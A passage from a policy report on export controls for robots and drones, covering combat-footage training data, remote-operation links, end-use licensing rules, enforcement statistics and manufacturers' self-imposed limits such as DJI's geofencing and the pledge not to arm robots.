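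These substitutes already make up much of the training data. According to Allshire and colleagues, NVIDIA trained GR00T N1 on 88 hours of real teleoperation and 780,000 synthetic recordings. *AXIS* (2026) describes more than 50,000 demonstrations collected on a simulated arm with the help of an online community, and contributors to a project like this don't need a robot.

Withholding civilian recordings would therefore probably delay a capable army by a few months at most. It would do much more harm to a university with two robots and no recording staff. The recordings also fail the separability test, since an arm that can fold boxes and unlock doors is useful to almost anyone.

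This could change if reliable robots need millions of hours of recordings from working fleets. Only companies with many robots in homes and warehouses would have that much data, and a rival could not collect as much with 20 stations. Nobody has shown that robots need this much data, and a government considering a control should look for evidence that they do first.

### Who holds combat footage

A vision model that guides a drone has to recognise tanks under netting, in snow, at night and through a camera with a poor signal. The best source of such images is footage from a war, because an army can't stage realistic combat footage in a laboratory.

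Ukraine's defence ministry has gathered labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones in a platform called Avengers Labs. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million frames, mostly from DELTA, the army's battle-management system. The ministry says a system trained on them detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. It gives no false-alarm rate, so the figure does not show how far soldiers can trust the system.

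The main obstacle to copying this is getting the footage to choose the frames from, which few states have. Any state could pay for the labelling. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames amount to only 46 hours of video. If each frame takes 30 seconds to label, the whole set takes about 42,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working for a year.

*Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the private American company Enabled Intelligence is offering a dataset with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. UNITED24 Media says the dataset is open to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. One careless approval could give a large amount of raw footage to someone who should not have it.

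Russia does not need Ukraine's footage because it has its own. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a Russian state media report, says that the defence ministry has opened a store of processed drone video to developers and that more than 40 organisations have joined. A control on Ukrainian data can do more to limit armies that have not fought a drone war and armed groups that have only a few videos of their own, though Russia could still share its collection with any of them.

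### Ukraine's terms for sharing it

Ukraine lets companies train models on its footage without giving them a copy. Rules that the government adopted on 12 March 2026 forbid any direct access that would let a company extract, copy or transfer the footage, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters.

To use the platform, companies must have clean sanctions records and no ties to Russia. The ministry reviews each proposal within 30 days and then signs an agreement that sets where and for how long the company may use the platform, and how the ministry will check that use. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for the usage rights. Foreign defence authorities can join under a treaty or an access agreement, unless they are from Russia or from several other groups of states, including states under certain EU arms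 restrictions.

Ukraine built a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, with the American company Palantir. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, companies use the platform's visual and thermal images to train interceptor drones, especially to counter Shahed drones.

Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Avengers Labs, under an agreement of 24 August 2026. In return it offered the help of British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data to support decisions and identify targets.

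Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to submit proposals. Ukraine removes identifying details from the footage and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. British companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset.

This arrangement solves the main problem with controlling a file, because Ukraine can end a partner's access and the partner has no copy to keep. Partners also have a reason to stay on good terms with Ukraine, since footage goes out of date as armies change their vehicles and camouflage.

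To put its trained model on a drone, a company still has to take the model out of the secure system. Anyone who captures or buys the model gets most of the benefit of the training footage without seeing it. Ukraine's rules partly deal with this by counting AI models, as well as databases, among the project's military goods. The ministry needs a permit from the state export-control service to export them. Enforcing this requirement for a model on thousands of drones will be much harder than guarding one database.

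### Should data be central to export controls?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue more broadly that "a focus on training data is key" to export controls on AI, and combat footage is the best example. They see nothing distinctive in AI's chips and code, so they focus on what a system learns from. Limits on computing power miss small models built for one military task, which can do that task better than a large general model. They also think withholding a model's weights is futile, because an attacker can copy its behaviour or recover some of its training data by querying it. American export law already covers some military data, so they suggest extending it to data for AI used in intelligence, surveillance and command.

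Khlaaf and colleagues worry mainly about personal data, which companies scrape from the internet or buy from brokers to train general models. An army could use those models to find and target people. The researchers cite Israeli targeting systems in Gaza that relied on personal data, although those were not general models. They want developers to keep personal data out of commercial models and governments to restrict its sale and export.

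The point about small models holds for robots, since most robot policies need very little computing. The rest of the argument is harder to apply. A recording of a robot folding a towel identifies nobody and teaches a skill that soldiers and civilians share. For a walking policy, there may be no recording to withhold. A government would then have to control the simulator, which is the kind of ordinary software they say it cannot single out.

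Khlaaf and colleagues claim that outsiders can recover training data by questioning a model. If so, their proposal to control the data is not enough, and the government has to control the model too, which they accept for personal data. But the government would then have to stop a file of weights from crossing a border, the problem that data controls were supposed to avoid.

A narrower version of the proposal is more convincing. A state could require a licence for labelled footage of military targets from military sensors. Few civilian developers need this footage, and a small number of governments and companies hold most of the good collections. The control would not cover data for civilian tasks such as towel folding, and regulators would not have to guess how a general model might be used.

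### China controls the recording system, not the recordings

In the November 2026 controls on legged robots from China's Ministry of Commerce, the entry for "data collection and model training systems" requires a licence for the recording program but does not mention the recordings.

The recordings might still fall under the Export Control Law's rule on related data, but much of what Chinese companies have published would be hard to fit under it. AgiBot made its large collection with wheeled robots, which the legged-robot entries do not cover. Unitree's published humanoid recordings, about 31 hours in total, do come from a legged robot, but anyone who wanted them has had time to download them.

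Controlling the system makes sense if a buyer could not otherwise record good data. For robot arms, a buyer clearly can, because Allshire and colleagues have published their hardware design and training code, and other researchers have published leader arms that a laboratory can partly 3D-print. Whole-body control of a humanoid is harder, but researchers have shown that a single camera can track a person's movements for a robot to copy. The entry will probably inconvenience foreign laboratories that bought a complete Chinese package of robot, recording tools and training software, but an army with its own engineers would lose little.

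### Steering a robot from abroad

A robot does not need a good policy if a person is steering it, and that person can be in another country if the link is fast enough. In 2025 the news site Rest of World reported that workers in Manila monitored robots restocking shelves in Japanese shops and took over when a robot had trouble. If the company records these interventions, it also gets corrections like those that taught the robot to fold boxes.

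The link determines what a distant operator can do. This table gives typical round-trip signal delays.

| Link | Round-trip delay | Distance a drone at 100 km/h flies in that time | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own radio | Under 50 milliseconds | Up to 1.4 m | Someone with a jammer |
| Low-orbit satellite | About 50 milliseconds | 1.4 m | The satellite company |
| Mobile network, operator abroad | 100–200 milliseconds | 3–6 m | The network where the robot is |
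| High-orbit satellite | About 600 milliseconds | 17 m | The satellite company |

A robot dog that balances by itself can be operated remotely despite any of these delays if it walks slowly. The delay through a high-orbit satellite would be too long for an FPV pilot aiming at a moving vehicle.

China's rules partly control the link used for remote operation by requiring a licence for legged robots with a dedicated radio or satellite connection. A buyer can avoid this requirement by attaching a satellite terminal after the sale, since the smallest terminals weigh about a kilogram. However, the terminal only works with a subscription, which the satellite company can cancel at any time.

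Starlink, the satellite network run by the American company SpaceX, is the best example of a service control succeeding where years of hardware restrictions had failed. Russian buyers evaded sanctions by getting terminals through other countries, and by early 2026 Russian troops were using them to communicate and to steer some long-range drones. That February, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX began limiting service in Ukraine to registered terminals, and Russian units lost their connections within days.

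Ukrainian units also had to register their own terminals, and some lost service until they did. Russia could still use radio relays, cables and slower satellites. The method works only if the company is willing to act or a government can compel it, and if the company can tell one side's terminals from the other's.

Mobile networks are much harder to use to limit remote operation, because an exporting country cannot decide to shut down another country's network. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine reportedly steered its drones over Russian mobile networks, where a drone's modem looks much like a phone. Russia has since shut down mobile internet across whole regions when it expects drones, which also stops card payments and taxi apps.

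A government could also control the people who steer robots remotely. American arms rules already require approval for a "defense service", which includes helping foreigners operate a military item, even if no goods or files cross a border. An American who steers an armed robot for a foreign army would probably need approval, but one who steers an ordinary inspection robot probably would not, even if the customer passes the pictures to soldiers. China's new entries do not mention services. They cover platforms that connect legged robots to cloud servers, but a company that keeps the platform in China and sells only access might argue that it has exported nothing.

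Controls on remote operators would matter most for a group that has machines but no trained pilots. Large armies train their own pilots and would rarely trust a foreign contractor with an attack.

Controlling satellite links offers more leverage than controlling civilian recordings, because an army loses a link when the service ends but can keep a copy of a recording. But this leverage shrinks as robots do more by themselves. Ukraine's defence ministry lists, among the main uses for models trained on its footage, sending a machine into an area to find a target on its own, which the machine could do without a link.

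## Licensing by user, enforcement and manufacturers' own limits

Many robot parts, programs and recordings are so widely used that listing them for export control would hurt civilians. An end-use control depends on the buyer or the purpose, so unlike a voltage limit, it can distinguish a racing club from an army. The seller is the first one responsible for finding out who is really buying.

### Military users in American, European and Chinese rules

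The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence for a specified set of items if the exporter knows they are for a military use or user in Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua or Venezuela. For Russia and Belarus, the requirement covers every item under US jurisdiction. Iraq has a separate rule. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the items are for such a use or user, and officials can infer it when an exporter deliberately avoids the facts.

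Military users include armed forces, national police, intelligence agencies and anyone whose activities are meant to support military uses. A private workshop that builds attack drones for an army would count. BIS names some of these users, but its list is incomplete for companies inside the countries concerned, so a seller who finds no match still has to investigate. BIS normally refuses license applications for exports to military users.

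The August 2026 drone rule added the newly decontrolled drones to the specified items, as Steptoe notes. But if a part has no entry at all, as may well be true of a hobby motor, an American distributor could sell it to a Chinese army workshop without a licence under this rule, unless BIS had told the distributor that it needed one. The same sale to a Russian workshop would require a licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse.

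The EU's catch-all clause is Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). If officials inform an exporter that an unlisted item may be for a restricted use, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify officials, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use, so the same order can need a licence in one EU country but not in another.

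For conventional weapons, the clause applies only to countries under an arms embargo, and it defines military use narrowly, mainly as building the item into something on a military list. A motor that goes into an attack drone fits this definition, but an unmodified robot dog that soldiers use to look into buildings arguably doesn't, because nobody has built it into anything. The American rule avoids this gap by covering military users as well as military uses. EU sanctions cover many such goods bound for Russia, but Article 4 alone might not. It is also unclear whether the clause's military part applies to China, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, not the kind of formal decision the regulation describes.

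China combines a broad ban with lists of named companies. According to Yicai Global's *China Bars 'Dual-Use' Exports to 20 Japanese Entities Over 'Remilitarization' Concerns*, in January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for any use that could strengthen Japan's military. In February it put 20 Japanese entities on its control list and another 20 on a watch list. MOFCOM (2026), China's commerce ministry, set out what each list means:

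- **Control list:** Chinese exporters may not sell dual-use items to these entities, and companies in other countries may not pass on Chinese-made ones.
- **Watch list:** these are buyers whose end users or uses the ministry could not verify. Exporters cannot use simplified procedures for them, and have to submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not help Japan's military. The usual deadline for a licensing decision does not apply.

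In June China added ten American entities to the control list. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, the marine robot maker Jaia Robotics and the magnet producer MP Materials among them. Chinese officials can also act against buyers on neither list. dev.ua's *China restricts exports of key components for Ukrainian drones* relays a report that they have blocked parts going to EU countries when they suspected the real destination was Ukraine.

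Checking a buyer's name against a list can miss a listed company that buys through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November during a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary can often buy what its parent cannot, unless the seller knows that the goods will go to the parent.

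### One order of drone motors

In an invented example, a trading company in a country bordering Russia asks an American distributor for 8,000 FPV motors at $15 each, a $120,000 order. The company says the motors are for a drone-racing league.

The distributor checks the company and its owners against the lists and finds no match. But the company is three months old and has never sold sports equipment, and 8,000 motors are enough for 2,000 drones. A league of 100 pilots who each wore out three sets of four motors a year would need only 1,200 motors. This mismatch between buyer and quantity is the best warning sign, although a salesperson who knows nothing about drone racing could easily miss it.

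The distributor might also notice that an unrelated company is paying, that the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder, or that the buyer doesn't want the usual technical support. Each can have an innocent explanation. The distributor can ask for a signed statement from the league and contact the league directly. If it still has doubts, it should apply for a licence or refuse the order.

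Licensing officers may have intelligence reports on the buyer and records of its other applications, which the distributor can't see. They can also have someone visit the buyer before deciding.

If the order goes ahead, the exporter files a customs declaration with the goods' code, value, quantity and recipient. Officers can open the crate and count the motors. But the customs code for small electric motors also covers motors for toys and fans, so officers can learn little about military use from even an honest declaration. They are more likely to stop the crate because its route is unusual or because an investigator has flagged the buyer.

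China requires more technical detail on the export declaration. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement on legged robots requires exporters to declare a controlled robot's export-control code. As with drones, they also have to declare the figures for a robot that falls just below a limit. A top speed of 19 km/h would presumably be close enough to the 20 km/h limit to trigger this duty, though the announcement doesn't define "close". Officers can weigh a robot at the port, but they need a test track to measure its speed and a test rig to measure its joint torque. The declaration is probably most useful later, as evidence against an exporter who gave false figures.

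The announcement gives customs codes for robots and joints but none for software or know-how. Customs officers can hold a crate at the border, but software that makes a robot walk can be sent over the internet, where it looks like other encrypted traffic. EU and American law both count sending a controlled file abroad as an export, but investigators usually have to prove the transfer afterwards from contracts, messages and server records.

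Overton (2026) reports in *BAE Systems fined $36m over 104 US arms export violations* that BAE's breaches included unauthorised transfers of sensitive military data to China. A government can also require service providers to check their customers. The November chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to find out who owns the companies that rent their computing power, because no goods cross a border when those companies use it.

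American officials can also check physical goods after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how an officer visits the buyer and looks for the goods. The result is "favorable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer can't complete the check. If the racing league has disappeared, the result is "unverified", and BIS should put the trading company on a watch list. That would help with the company's next order, but the 8,000 motors could already be in Russia.

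### Checks, staff and penalties

In the 2024 financial year, BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 10,000. This rate understates the chance that a suspicious shipment is checked, because most exports are harmless and BIS picks the ones it considers risky. Even if a suspicious shipment were a hundred times more likely to be checked, its chance would be only 1%. An army that split an order among 20 importers would then have an 82% chance of avoiding any check (0.99²⁰).

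BIS also mishandled many of the checks it had selected. Of 642 checks over five years, the auditors found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put buyers with unsatisfactory results on the watch list. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors, then added the missing buyers or opened investigations. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found similar weaknesses in the checks meant to keep goods from Russia and Belarus.

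Staffing explains part of this. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the agency had 299 enforcement posts and 25 officials stationed abroad, and asked to increase these to 669 and 65. As the head of BIS, Kessler had a reason to stress the shortage, but the audit also suggests that the agency is short of staff. More staff would not fix everything, because the case system cannot alert supervisors to overdue checks. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded posts had grown from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024.

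Penalties have risen much faster than staffing. According to Kessler, BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. A few large cases can greatly change these totals. The table shows some of the cases described by Kessler or by Peters (2026) in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*.

| Company | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Sent chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted company |
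| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Exported chip-design software to blacklisted companies |
| Bosch | $36 million | Supplied electronics and car software that reached a blacklisted company |
| Exyte | $1.5 million | Failed to prevent transfers to blacklisted companies within one country |

None of these cases involves drones or robots, but the Exyte case shows that BIS enforces its rule on transfers within a country. A Chinese university that lent an American robot to an army laboratory could therefore face a penalty without shipping anything. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), Exyte reported its own violations, which helped reduce its penalty from a possible $5.7 million.

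Fines work best against companies like these, which have assets and want to keep trading. Peters wants to raise the maximum civil fine, which is now twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For the $120,000 motor order, the maximum is already more than three times the value of the goods. A fine that large should worry the American distributor, but the trading company's owners can close it and open another. Higher fines would mainly give suppliers more reason to check new customers carefully.

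### Delays, universities and small firms

BIS took an average of 38 days to process each licence application in the 2023 financial year and refused about 2%. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, and an official described the backlog as the longest in more than 30 years. Delay can encourage violations. Kharon, which sells compliance services, describes a supplier, Coastal, that worried about delay and made large sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without waiting for a licence.

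Compliance costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A specialist costing $120,000 a year would take 6% of revenue at a robot maker with $2 million in sales, but 0.12% at one with $100 million. A small firm without a specialist depends on free government advice. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that official training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen, and Powers (2026), also writing for CSIS, describes the same shift from engagement to enforcement. The budget request might make the imbalance worse. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it includes money for 290 new special agents but no plan to expand licensing support, outreach or guidance.

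A government can reduce the licensing burden by approving reliable buyers in advance. Miller & Chevalier describe an American programme that lets approved foreign companies receive certain dual-use items without individual licences. A similar arrangement could suit a power company that regularly buys inspection robots and is willing to let officials visit. It would do little for a start-up that sells mostly to new customers.

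Universities and their staff can be penalised for sharing restricted data as well as for shipping equipment. The American professor John Reece Roth was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009 after giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project. In 2013 the University of Massachusetts Lowell agreed to a suspended $100,000 penalty for sending an atmospheric instrument to Pakistan's space agency, which was on an American blacklist. The instrument was not on the control list and would not have needed a licence for most other buyers in Pakistan.

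These two cases don't show how much legitimate research the rules prevent, and there are no good figures on that. Righetti and Boulanin find that most technical universities offer no dedicated teaching on dual-use risk, although roboticists will probably have to deal with export rules at some point. A researcher who doesn't understand the rules may break them, or may turn down a harmless collaboration to be safe.

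### DJI's sales halt and flight limits

Manufacturers can refuse customers before a government requires it. On 26 April 2022, DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its compliance. The company said it opposed any use of its drones to cause harm and was not taking a position on either country.

The halt covered DJI's own business, but independent traders could buy the same drones elsewhere and resell them. In March 2023 the New York Times reported, citing Russian customs data, that more than $12 million worth of drones and drone parts, including DJI products, had gone from China to Russia in the year after the invasion. Both armies kept using DJI drones in large numbers. To stop the resale, DJI would have had to restrict sales by distributors worldwide, and even then a reseller could still have bought a few drones at a time from ordinary shops.

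For years, DJI also built its drones with software that prevented them from taking off in certain areas, such as around airports, unless the user got permission. In several European countries in 2024, and in the United States in January 2025, the company replaced most of these blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It argued that responsibility belonged with the pilot and that regulators now had other tools, including a rule requiring drones to broadcast their identity.

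The change matters more for airports than for battlefields. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, note that manufacturers usually load permanent restrictions in advance, while authorities have few ways to enforce temporary ones on a drone that doesn't comply. A front line moves too often for a fixed map of restricted areas, and blocking the whole country would also ground rescue services' drones. Users have also removed manufacturers' locks, and FPV drones with open-source flight software never had DJI's limits.

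### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software they develop for them, and not to help others do so. The six organisations also said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and look into technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation.

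None of the six appears to have armed a robot since the pledge, but others have armed their products. The US Marines' rocket-launcher test with a Unitree robot came a year later. In 2024 an American company began selling a $9,420 robot dog with a flamethrower, apparently built on a Unitree model. When armed robot dogs appeared in China's exercise with Cambodia that year, Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military. That may well be true, but an army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer.

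An army can also buy robots from a company that never signed the pledge. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, had shown one with a rifle in 2021 and did not sign. In 2024, the US Army tested a gun turret mounted on one of the company's robots in Saudi Arabia.

Nobody checks whether manufacturers keep the pledge, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Boston Dynamics goes further by prohibiting customers from arming its general-purpose robots, which gives it grounds to withdraw support if it learns that a customer has done so. The company can often detect violations because it handles repairs and software updates and can match a serial number to a sale, but it has less incentive to look closely when the customer is placing a large order.

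Even if manufacturers complied fully, the pledge would not cover most of what soldiers have done with legged robots so far. A robot dog used to inspect a trench or a tunnel carries no weapon, so its maker can sell it to an army without breaking the pledge.
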